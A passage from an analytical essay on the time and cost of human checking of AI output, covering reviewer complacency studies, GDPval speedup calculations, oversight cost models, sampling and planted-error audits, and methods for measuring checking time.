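In Lijo's example, a little extra repair work would hardly change the best checking time, because an escaped error wastes ten hours. Extra repair work matters more when an escaped error has almost no consequence for the reviewer, as was probably true for people doing paid online tasks. Under the model, higher stakes should increase checking, but bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect, possibly because they were too small.

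People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. This fits the idea that trust reduces checking, although sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

Some people cut back on checking deliberately. Interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Others realised only afterwards that they had been checking less. One said that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Survey questions about skipped checks, such as Glean's, can count only the checks that respondents know they skipped.

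People can also be confident in answers they cannot check. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave four maths problems of increasing difficulty to students and staff at a German university, in three rounds of 21, 36 and 23 people. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest, the share who believed their AI-assisted answer was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who were right, and 13.8 points higher than the share who thought they could prove it.

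These figures are shaky, partly because the study had no control group and relied on volunteers. The accuracy figures for the first three problems match 20, 17 and 14 people out of 21, but the figure for the hardest matches 11 out of 23, so the decline may compare different groups. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third round and gives much larger maximum gaps of 80.8 and 16.8 points.

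If the finding is even roughly right, it matters for the model, because k is high for people who can't easily verify an answer. When finding an error takes an hour on average, q\* rises to 10.2% (60 ÷ 590), so a draft with a 10% error rate isn't worth checking. Work that is very hard to check may therefore go unchecked, even by someone who knows how often the AI is wrong.

### When a machine has already checked

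Companies often put an automated check before the human one, and this can make people less careful. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others saw marks that a robot had supposedly placed on the defects. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but five defects in the last 80 were unmarked.

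Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while those working after the robot found 3.3. But the two groups spent about the same time on each picture, uncovered about as much of it with the mouse and reported similar effort, so timings, activity logs and questionnaires would not have revealed the difference.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students looked without paying full attention, which would mean a higher k in the model. If the detection formula applies, students working after the robot would have needed about 1.7 times as long to find as many defects as those working alone. The AI reviewer, by contrast, corrected the planted error every time it looked at a line that exposed it.

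The study was small, and its result is barely statistically significant. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would probably not have reached the usual threshold. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance.

How hard a second checker works seems to depend on how reliable the first one is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier experiments in which people didn't slack off when checking after a moderately reliable partner, and some in which a poor partner made them work harder.

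A field experiment with 181 recruiters tested a similar idea. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that a more accurate AI gives people less reason to make an effort, and that people and the AI together can do worse than they would with a less accurate one. Recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none, according to a summary of the results by the management scholar Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*.

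### Less checking can be the right response

People should check less when errors are rare or do little harm. In the table, k stays at 5 minutes and R at 10, and only the harm from an undetected error changes.

| Cost of an escaped error | Error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile | Best checking time at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 100% | None |
| 60 minutes | 10% | None |
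| 600 minutes | 0.85% | 12.3 minutes |
| 6,000 minutes | 0.08% | 23.9 minutes |

If an error takes only 15 minutes to deal with later, it isn't worth spending an average of 5 minutes finding it and 10 repairing it. Counting every skipped check as a missing cost would therefore exaggerate the problem.

An online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) supports this reply. Participants judged whether statements were true, with or without an AI's estimate of the probability. Seeing the estimate reduced the average time per statement from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and the share of judgments that used outside sources from 69.4% to 63.0%. Yet accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%, because the AI's information improved accuracy more than the reduced effort lowered it.

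The best arrangement let the AI decide when its confidence was very high and gave people the remaining statements, along with the AI's estimates. Accuracy reached 74.9%, compared with about 73.3% if the AI had decided everything, and average human time fell by more than half. The experiment used GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that human help would add almost nothing to accuracy with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

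These results depend on knowing when to trust the AI. The researchers had verified answers for the statements, so they could adjust the AI's estimates until statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true about 70% of the time. Office workers rarely have verified answers to do this with. The experiment also treated every mistake as equally serious, whereas one wrong figure in a contract can matter more than a hundred in a draft memo.

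In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tracked 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made by 400 repeat reviewers over about seven months. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Without a measure of quality, it is very hard to tell whether these changes reflect sensible trust or complacency.

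The researchers think complacency is the most likely explanation, because approvals rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date, and approvals of human-written code fell over the same period. They also argue that reviewers who had learned to trust good code would have kept inspecting it as closely, so the number of their comments wouldn't have fallen.

That last argument is weak, because comments mostly record problems, so better code gets fewer of them. Even a careful reviewer should spend less time on code as errors become rarer. The agents received updates during the period, so their code may have improved, but Yu, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality. The reviewers may have become careless or may have had good reason to check less.

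In one case in Lijo's experiment, a cheaper Claude model wrote 140 briefs with no natural errors. The reviewer had no information about this record, so it checked every line of the 20 briefs it received, and it corrected none. Given the stakes described in its instructions, it could have skipped the work, but Lijo knew that only because all 140 briefs had been compared with the filings in an independent check.

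## How large is the gap, and can oversight at scale be afforded?

No study described so far asked people how long they had spent checking AI output and then timed that same checking. The closest comparisons cover other quantities, and the differences range from almost none to sevenfold.

| Estimate or simple record | Compared with | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR developers' task-by-task logs | Screen recordings | Slowdown in total task time | 24% against 25% |
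| Forecasts for short tasks | A hidden timer on other people | Total time with AI | 43.3 against 86.2 seconds (2.0 times) |
| Time before accepting a Copilot suggestion, checked first | Labelled checking, including later checks | Checking time | 3.96 against 7.03 seconds (1.8 times) |
| Time before accepting a Copilot suggestion, checked later | Labelled checking, including later checks | Checking time | 3.25 against 15.21 seconds (4.7 times) |
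| METR developers' beliefs | Logged task times | Time saved by AI | 20% saved against 19% lost (39 points) |
| Hawaiian clinicians' survey answers | Record-system log | Weekly saving outside clinic hours | 2.2 against 0.3 hours (about 7 times) |

Averaging these results would be meaningless. The first four ratios average about 2.4, but one compares a diary with a video and another compares one group's guesses with a different group's performance. The 39-point figure can't be included in the average because it depends on how long developers imagined the work would have taken by hand.

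A ratio for a whole task is also a poor measure of how accurately people remember checking. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes with AI, including 20 minutes of checking, and the person remembers 30 minutes in total, a ratio of two. They may remember all 20 minutes of checking and have forgotten most of the prompting, or they may remember only 5 minutes of checking, which is a fourfold error.

Only the Copilot rows are about checking, and neither side of that comparison comes from a survey. They show how much checking a simple log misses, so they can't be used to correct survey answers. Those answers could even be too high, as the programming students' were.

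### What 10,000 outputs a week would cost

Overseeing AI work takes time for checking, for repairing the errors that people find and for dealing with those they miss. For N outputs, the total in minutes is:

N × [s × V + s × q × d × R + q × (1 − s × d) × c]

Here s is the share of outputs that people check, and d is the share of errors that a check finds. As in Lijo's model, V is the checking time, q the error rate, R the repair time and c the cost of an escaped error.

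Suppose a company produces 10,000 AI outputs a week and checks them all. Its staff estimate from memory that each check takes three minutes, which comes to 500 hours a week (10,000 × 3 ÷ 60), or 12.5 people working 40 hours each. If checks take 1.8 times as long, the company needs 900 hours. At 4.7 times, it needs 2,350 hours, or nearly 59 people. This is only a stress test, because the multipliers are for correcting logged times, not estimates from memory.

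In Lijo's example, the best check lasts 12.3 minutes per draft when 10% of drafts contain an error. At that rate, checking would take the company 2,050 hours a week. The table also uses the example's other values: 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 if the check misses it.

| Minutes per check | Checking | Rework | Escaped errors | Total hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (as reported) | 500 | 75 | 5,488 | 6,063 |
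| 5.4 (1.8 times) | 900 | 110 | 3,396 | 4,406 |
| 12.3 (required) | 2,050 | 152 | 854 | 3,056 |
| 14.1 (4.7 times) | 2,350 | 157 | 596 | 3,103 |

This company would be better off if its staff were underreporting the time they spend checking. Payroll costs for checking would be higher than managers think, but the extra checking would catch errors that cost far more. The worst case is that staff spend only the three minutes they report. Each week, the company would then spend 500 hours on checking and lose almost 5,500 hours to the 549 errors that get through.

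The totals also show which jobs are worth giving to AI. Each output takes 36 minutes overall with three-minute checks and 18 minutes with 12.3-minute checks, so AI saves time on a job that takes half an hour by hand only if the longer check is used. This ignores the time spent on prompting, which would make AI look worse, and the errors people make when they work by hand, which would make it look better.

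### The inputs that matter most

If the company only wants to know how many checkers to employ, it should worry most about how long each check takes. It can count its outputs and decide what share to check, but its estimate of the time per check could be several times too high or too low.

For the total cost, other inputs matter more. The next table changes one input at a time, starting from three-minute checks and 6,063 hours.

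| Change | Total hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Half the error rate | 3,282 | −46% |
| Half the cost of an escaped error | 3,319 | −45% |
| Twice as long per check | 4,128 | −32% |
| Half the repair time | 6,026 | −1% |
| Only half the outputs checked, chosen at random | 8,032 | +32% |

The error rate and the cost of an escaped error have the largest effects, and a survey about checking time measures neither.

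The results also depend on the assumption that an escaped error wastes ten hours. If it wastes one hour, the total is 1,124 hours with three-minute checks and 1,000 hours with no checking. So a company that doesn't know whether its errors waste one hour or ten can't tell whether to employ 51 checkers or none.

### Why checking limits the speedup

Checking also limits how much AI can speed up a single job. The clearest example comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks and their own finished work. Other experts then compared that work with the AI's without knowing which was which.

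On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, an expert needs an average of 404 minutes to do each task, and reviewing an AI version takes 109 minutes. GPT-5 produced its version in about 4.5 minutes. That is about 90 times faster than the expert, but it leaves out the time spent on review.

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the speedup for an expert who tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and redoes the task by hand if it isn't good enough:

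404 ÷ [4.5 + 109 + (1 − w) × 404]

Graders preferred GPT-5's version on 39% of tasks (w = 0.39), which gives a speedup of 1.12 times. The speedup is 1.39 times if the expert keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, both approaches took longer than working by hand.

Even if GPT-5 never failed, the expert would still spend 113.5 minutes waiting and reviewing, so the speedup couldn't exceed 3.6 times. Lijo calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a job a tool can't speed up limits the speedup of the whole. If the AI also answered instantly, the limit would rise only to 3.7 times.

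The 3.6 figure is less exact than it looks because it is a self-reported time divided by a measured one. Experts estimated the 404 minutes themselves, though other reviewers corrected obvious mistakes. Software timed the 109 minutes of review. If the experts overestimated by a quarter, the limit is about 2.8 times. The graders were also comparing two or more versions of the same work, which managers don't normally do when they review a draft. If a normal review takes half as long, the limit rises to 6.8 times.

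The estimated speedup of 1.12 times is probably too low, because it assumes that an expert redoes every task on which the AI's version lost. When other experts looked again at GPT-5's losing versions, only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If an expert redid only that share of the losing versions, the speedup would be about 2.2 times. The calculation also leaves out the time spent reviewing human work, although many workplaces require that review. If human work also needs 109 minutes of review, the speedup rises from 1.12 to 1.20 times.

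### Better models run into the same limit

GPT-5's results describe the situation in 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9% of GDPval tasks. Putting that rate into the formula with the old times gives a speedup of 2.3 times for one try and 3.0 times for repeated tries. The estimate is a little generous because it counts ties as successes, and it assumes review still takes 109 minutes.

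As models improve, review takes up a larger share of the total task time, rising from 30% with GPT-5 (109 of 360 minutes) to 62% with GPT-5.5 (109 of 175). Replacing GPT-5.5 with a perfect model would save another 61 minutes per task, and halving the review time would save about 55.

More recent scores are harder to use because they don't show how often an expert would accept a model's work. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of the test and rates models with Elo scores, a system from chess that ranks players against each other. It put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, this means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two.

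The need for rework also varies greatly between tasks. With GDPval's times, AI saves time only if more than 28% of its versions are good enough (113.5 ÷ 404). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of training-run checks, one kind of AI research task, but fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. The best model scores 12% on the deliberately difficult test in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). The 28% threshold won't be exactly right for these tasks, since reviewing them may take a larger or smaller share of the time. Still, whether the same agent saves time could easily depend on the task.

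### Will human checking become the bottleneck?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people's capacity to verify AI work will become the main limit on economic growth. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which are much harder to expand. AI can therefore do more and more work that people can't afford to check.

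They point out that the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced results people could judge in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks take more effort to verify, but competition still pushes companies to hand them over to AI. A company that skips the checks keeps the savings and leaves part of the risk to others.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, so if AI takes over entry-level tasks, fewer juniors will become experts.

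The economist Carl Benedikt Frey makes a similar case in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). He calls the time spent checking a "verification tax" and expects it to be heaviest where mistakes are costly and hard to see. He cites the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed a court motion with invented citations that its own reviewers missed and the opposing lawyers found. In customer support, where answers are easier to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%.

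The volume of AI work is growing fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers often run several coding agents at once. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the agents run for 24.8 hours in total per human workday. A researcher watching them live for eight hours could follow only about a third of that. But agent hours don't measure output, since many hours of work may produce a single page that someone can read in ten minutes.

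The argument is weaker where it claims that the cost of checking can't fall nearly as fast as the cost of automation. Catalini, Hui and Wu offer a theoretical model, not measurements of how long checks take. They also think companies and governments can avoid the bottleneck by investing in better records of what agents do, reliable reference data and training for checkers. In the hypothetical company, doubling the number of outputs doubles checking hours only if people keep checking the same share of outputs and spend the same number of minutes on each.

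### Better evidence makes checks shorter

Two small experiments tested whether a better interface can shorten a check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people aged 18 to 26 to review long AI answers before passing them to a teammate. Each person reviewed one answer with U-Lens and one with a simpler interface, and could check only five points in each. The simpler interface labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. U-Lens listed specific doubtful points in order of priority and explained what might be wrong with them.

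A check took 2.65 minutes with U-Lens, 25% less than the 3.52 minutes it took with the labels. The whole task took 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8.

U-Lens probably helped more by showing people where to look. With the labels, people spent an average of 1.75 of their five checks on statements with no error, compared with 0.13 with U-Lens. That works out to about 13 real errors checked per hour with U-Lens and 7 with the labels. They still made mistakes, judging 72.5% of the points correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Mei and colleagues found that the marked points could distract people from the rest of the answer, and one participant admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. People may therefore be more likely to miss an error that U-Lens fails to mark.

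*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) studies how people check agents that search the web. Across 96 agent runs, only about 3 of the 12 steps in an average run mattered for verifying the answer. The paper's tool, also called HANSEL, picks out the web pages behind an answer and opens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place.

Fourteen people then checked eight answers each, half of which were wrong. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 130.4 seconds with HANSEL, 22% less than the 167.7 seconds they took with the agent's full log and ordinary links. They reached the right answer in 82.1% of cases with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference that could again be due to chance.

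When the agent was wrong, people using HANSEL submitted the right answer 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.7% without it. Their average confidence was 6.05 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.82 without it. Zhang and colleagues warn that some participants merely confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps. A tool that makes people much more confident but only slightly more accurate, if at all, could lead them to check less next time.

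Both experiments used short tasks with answers that people could look up, so the savings may not carry over to checking a legal brief or a large code change. Even if they do, a 25% cut in checking time lets a company check only a third more outputs in the same hours. The software company that told its engineers to double their output had 3.1 times as many pull requests just over a year later.

Faster checks can also improve quality. In Lijo's example, if finding an error takes 25% less time, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 10.3, and the share of outputs with an undetected error falls from 0.85% to 0.64%. Checkers find more errors per minute, so a more thorough search is worthwhile.

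### Sampling and AI reviewers

Checking a random sample saves time, but it catches errors only in the sampled outputs. If the hypothetical company spends 12.3 minutes on each of a random 10% of outputs, checking takes only 205 hours a week, but the total time lost rises to about 9,300 hours because most errors go undetected.

A targeted sample can do much better. Suppose software flags 30% of the outputs, and these contain 90% of the errors. Checking them takes 615 hours and brings the total to about 2,520 hours, compared with 3,056 for checking everything.

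A random sample is more useful for finding out whether the company can stop checking. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident that the error rate is below an acceptable level, the company must audit a number of drafts equal to about 3 divided by that level, and find no errors. For a level of 0.85%, that is 352 drafts. At 12.3 minutes each, the audit would take 72 hours, once, instead of 2,050 hours every week. The audit should take longer than that, because a 12.3-minute check misses some errors. The result also applies only to the kind of task audited, and relying on it after switching to a new model would be risky.

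AI reviewers could reduce the human work much further. In Anthropic's coding study, the automated check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. But it is harder to judge the quality of a report or a design than to recognize a plainly dangerous command. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. These figures measure agreement on which version is preferred, so they don't show how many errors the grader would catch. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

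Catalini and colleagues mainly object that AI reviewers may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. Suppose 10,000 outputs contain 1,000 errors, and two AI reviewers each catch 80% of them. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, 40 errors remain, but if they miss exactly the same errors, 200 remain. In that case, the second review catches no further errors and creates false confidence.

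AI review also takes money and time. In Lijo's test with the cheaper Claude model, having a stronger model review its briefs cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write them alone. No errors got through either way. A company might still accept that price, because a minute of AI work usually costs far less than a minute of human work.

### Rare, severe failures need a different calculation

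The calculations above suit ordinary errors, which are fairly common and can be corrected later. Average minutes are a poor guide to rare failures that do severe harm. Suppose that each week, one of the company's 10,000 outputs is a command that would delete a customer's database. If a 12.3-minute check catches it 91% of the time, as the model implies, one such command gets through about every 12 weeks. If people catch it only half the time because they rarely see one, a command gets through every two weeks. The average check lasts 12.3 minutes in both cases, and even an extra hour spent on the dangerous command would raise that average by only 0.006 minutes.

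Random sampling hardly helps to catch rare failures. A weekly sample of 500 outputs is enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within about three percentage points, but it would include the dangerous command only about once every 20 weeks. By Lijo's rule, to show that such failures occur in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs, the company would have to audit about 30,000 outputs, which is everything it produces in three weeks, and find no such failures.

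Severe failures can also cancel out the average time saving. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing GDPval versions as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. That is about 1.8% of all its versions, and the 1.12-times speedup doesn't include the time these failures would waste. Suppose review misses one in ten of them. If each missed failure wastes ten hours, the expected loss is about a minute per task. If each wastes 1,000 hours, the expected loss is 110 minutes per task, and using GPT-5 becomes slower than working by hand (0.86 times as fast).

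A company can still oversee severe risks carefully if it knows in advance which outputs pose them. If only 50 of its 10,000 weekly outputs can delete data or move money, checking each of those for an hour takes 50 hours, about 2% of the time needed to check all 10,000 for 12.3 minutes each.

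## How should the cost of checking be measured?

A company can measure the cost of checking by surveying everyone who uses AI and closely timing a small random sample of them. Suppose 1,000 employees use AI. All of them answer a short survey, and software logs their activity for a month. The company picks 100 of them at random and times one week of their work in detail. Auditors then look for errors in a sample of the finished work.

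A study can collect rough data on everyone and detailed data on a subset, then use the detailed data to estimate the error in the rough data. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) describes this approach in medical research, where a computer extracts information from every patient's record and people then review a subset by hand.

The company shouldn't time only volunteers or the heaviest AI users, because their estimates may be unusually good or bad. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* used simulations to compare random samples with samples that favoured extreme cases. Favouring extreme cases sometimes made the results slightly more precise, but it also made the corrected estimates more biased, so the paper generally recommends a random sample.

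### Define checking, then time it as it happens

The company has to decide which activities count as checking before measuring the time spent on them, because researchers could change the total a lot by choosing the categories afterwards. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for tracking how far AI companies have automated their own research, has separate categories for directing AI, reviewing its output and debugging it. Someone who runs a test and finds a fault could still be unsure which category to use. A simple rule is to count running the test as checking and fixing the fault as rework.

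People also need to record their time while they work. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a programming experiment, 73 of 151 participants didn't finish a task in one sitting, which made the recorded submission times unreliable. The researchers therefore had to ask participants to estimate their time to the nearest half hour, and later removed 11 values of more than 16 hours.

The company should count the time of everyone who checks or repairs a piece of work, not just the person who used the AI. If each document or code change has a number, they can all record their minutes against it. The total should include corrections made after review. In Lijo's reanalysis of METR's first trial, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on these corrections when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it wasn't, although the difference could be due to chance. The company should time checks of human work in the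 same way, so that it can calculate how much checking time AI adds.

Delays should be recorded separately from the time spent reviewing, because a problem can get worse while nobody is working on it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) suggests measuring three delays: from an AI agent's action to an automatic alert, from the alert to human review, and from the review to a fix. In one OpenAI incident it describes, the alert came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, during which the agent could do harm.

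### Diaries, random prompts and recordings

An ordinary survey question is a poor way to measure how long the 100 people spend checking. Walthery and Gershuny (2019), in *Improving Stylised Working Time Estimates with Time Diary Data*, cite research showing that such questions work worst for short, sporadic activities, and much checking is short and sporadic. Observers also have trouble timing it, because they can't see what someone is thinking. *Mapping nurses’ activities in surgical hospital wards* notes that self-reports can be better than observation for mostly cognitive work.

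Asking people at random moments what they are doing avoids most of the memory problem. Van Hassel, van der Velden and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the precision of a time-sampling-based study among GPs*, texted 1,051 Dutch family doctors at a random moment in every three-hour period for a week. Each reply that the doctor was working counted as three hours of work. The average was 45.2 hours a week, give or take about 40 minutes.

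The company could send its 100 people one prompt in each of eight working hours for five days. If 10% of the 4,000 answers were "checking AI output", the estimate would be four hours in a 40-hour week. The margin of error would be about 22 minutes if the answers were independent. The actual margin would be wider, because some people check much more than others.

van Hassel and colleagues calculate that 100 doctors with hourly prompts would give the same precision as 300 with a prompt every three hours. That is probably too optimistic about frequent prompts, because their formula treats every answer as independent. Prompts also interrupt people and don't show how long any particular check took.

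A next-day diary interrupts less. Each morning, people write down what they did the previous day, in order. Diaries can give fairly accurate averages for groups. *A validation study of the Eurostat harmonised European time use study* (Harms, Gershuny and colleagues, 2019) had 131 people fill in a diary during the day while wearing a camera that took a picture every 20 to 30 seconds. The two methods gave averages within 10% of each other for eight of ten broad activities, but individual diaries were less reliable.

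The largest disagreement was about eating, which people often do alongside something else. People also often check while doing something else, such as watching an agent during a call, so a diary needs space for a second activity. Its time slots also need to be short. In the ten-minute slots that Harms and colleagues used, a three-minute check can go unrecorded if another activity took up the other seven minutes.

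For the 100 people, the best choice is probably a screen recording that each person labels by the next morning, much as the programmers in the Copilot study did, plus a short diary of work away from the screen, such as reading on paper.

Labelling is slow, so the company may want to use AI to label more people's activity. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes software that sorts on-screen activity automatically, though it would miss time spent thinking away from the computer. People should check a random subset of the AI's labels, which *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) requires in its checklist for AI-generated data. *What's in a Proof?* (2025) similarly used screen recordings to verify automatic labels on more than 18,000 logged events.

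### Correcting a survey with a small timed sample

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the 100 timed employees report an average of 4.25 hours of checking in the week, but the recordings show 2.9 hours. The company fits a straight line that predicts each person's actual time from their answer:

actual hours = 1.2 + 0.4 × reported hours

For each extra hour of checking that people report, they do only 24 more minutes on average. The company then applies the formula to the 900 people it didn't time.

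| Group | Average reported | Average measured or corrected | Total reported | Total measured or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 timed | 4.25 hours | 2.9 hours | 425 hours | 290 hours |
| 900 not timed | 4.5 hours | 3.0 hours | 4,050 hours | 2,700 hours |
| All 1,000 | 4.48 hours | 2.99 hours | 4,475 hours | 2,990 hours |

Without the correction, the survey would overstate checking time by about half. The correction formula raises the lowest answers and reduces the high ones, so a report of no checking becomes 1.2 hours and a report of ten hours becomes 5.2.

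Corrected answers are useful for groups but not for individuals. If people's actual times have a standard deviation of 1.5 hours around the line, the average for the 900 is accurate to within about 0.3 hours, but one person's figure could easily be wrong by three hours.

Walthery and Gershuny tested this kind of correction on British working hours. Two national surveys had collected both people's estimates of their weekly hours and week-long diaries in 15-minute blocks. The researchers modelled the difference and used the results to correct the much larger Labour Force Survey, which had no diaries. In six of nine comparisons, the corrected average came within an hour of the diary average. The method worked less well for women working part-time and seemed to work worst for men reporting more than 45 hours. A first attempt that used only year, gender and bands of reported hours was disappointing,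 so the company should probably add job type and amount of AI use to its formula.

The correction can fail in several ways:

- **The timing is wrong.** If the recordings miss an hour of reading on paper, the corrected figures will miss it too.
- **The timed people answer differently.** Keeping a record may improve their estimates, so the formula won't suit everyone else. Asking them the survey question before they label their recordings should help.
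- **The group or the tool changes.** *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* explains that a correction carries over only if people in both groups make the same kind of errors. A formula based on programmers may not work for lawyers, or for the same programmers after they switch to agents.
- **A few wild answers tilt the line.** One student in the study by Hart and colleagues reported eight hours for every hour worked.

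The company may also want to use the corrected hours to study whether people who check more let fewer errors through. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) warns that the correction removes bias only approximately in some models, including those with a yes-or-no outcome.

### Auditing the finished work

If the company measures only time, people who skip checks will look efficient. Auditors therefore need to count the errors left in finished work, without knowing whether the author used AI. Lijo defines an error as anything the task's owner would send back.

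The audit should include work done without AI, because people make mistakes too. If auditors miss a third of the errors in both kinds of work, the measured difference will be a third too small. A worse problem is that auditors may be better at spotting familiar human mistakes, which would make the AI-assisted work look better than it is.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests recording how much human review each output received. A simple comparison of error rates at different levels of review could mislead, though, because people tend to review risky work more closely. Closely reviewed work could therefore contain more errors even if review helps.

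### Planting errors to find the required checking time

A company can use audits to find errors that reviewers missed, but it can use planted errors to measure how long adequate checking takes. It puts known errors into copies of real outputs, gives reviewers different amounts of time and measures the share they find. If 10% of outputs normally contain an error and the company will accept errors in 1%, it needs to know how long reviewers take to find 90% of the errors. Lijo ran a version of this test on an AI reviewer, which caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

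The result depends on which errors the company plants. Lijo's reviewer caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company, but only 44% to 67% of each other kind of error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions of information from the papers, so a good test should include omissions. It should also count false alarms, which take time to investigate and which Litvak didn't measure.

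Planted errors can also be too obvious. Many airports add fake weapons to X-ray images to test their security staff. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that staff at one airport detected 88% of them. But when staff rated a sample of the images, 34% showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Pistillo and colleagues, who propose similar tests for people overseeing AI agents, think such tests probably overstate how many real problems people catch, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. A company can make planted errors less obvious by copying errors that its auditors have found in real work. It must also remove every planted error before anyone uses the output.

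### The break-even cost of a defect

Once the company knows how much time AI saves and how many extra errors get through, it can calculate how costly an error would have to be to cancel the saving. Lijo calls this the break-even defect cost:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra defects per task

Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task and adds three defects per 100 tasks. Over 100 tasks, the company saves 1,800 minutes, so it still saves time overall if each extra defect takes less than 600 minutes (1,800 ÷ 3), or ten hours, to deal with.

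The minutes saved should include everyone's time. If colleagues spend six more minutes reviewing each AI-assisted task, the saving falls to 12 minutes and the break-even cost to 400. If AI saves time and also reduces defects, the company doesn't need the calculation.

The result can be very uncertain because defects are rare. Suppose auditors find defects in 5% of 400 tasks done without AI and 8% of 400 done with it. The true difference could range from slightly below zero to about 6.4 percentage points, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 280 minutes upward, with no upper limit. With 2,000 tasks in each group, it would be between about 400 and 1,200 minutes.

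### How many clean audits justify not checking?

Lijo's rule for when a company can stop checking allows for lucky runs of clean drafts. If the true error rate were exactly q\*, the level below which checking isn't worthwhile, the chance of finding no errors in n audited drafts would be (1 − q\*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, which requires:

n ≥ ln 20 ÷ [−ln(1 − q\*)] ≈ 3/q\*

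For the 0.85% in Lijo's example, that gives 352 clean audits in a row, or about 440 if the auditors catch only 80% of errors. Lijo's 140 error-free briefs show only that the error rate was probably below 2.1%, assuming the briefs were independent.

The test is hard to pass. An AI that makes errors in 0.4% of drafts meets the standard for going unchecked, but it has only about a one-in-four chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row. A company that wants to allow one error should plan for about 560 audits from the start. Restarting the count after every error until a clean run appears would invalidate the test, because even a poor AI will eventually produce one.

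### Several agents and people who won't work without AI

People who supervise several agents at once, as some did in METR's second trial, should record what they are paying attention to instead of how long each task stays open. They attend to one thing at a time, whether watching an agent, checking an output or doing something else, so each minute counts once and the total can't exceed the elapsed time. Asking them at random times works well because they only have to say what has their attention then.

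Some employees may refuse to work without AI, as developers in METR's study did. This makes it hard to measure how much time AI saves, because that requires a comparison group working without it. The company can still measure checking time, which doesn't require such a group. It can also let everyone keep using AI and randomly assign outputs to a short or a long check. If the short check saves nine minutes per output but misses two more errors per 100 outputs, it is worthwhile only when each missed error causes less than 450 minutes of extra work.

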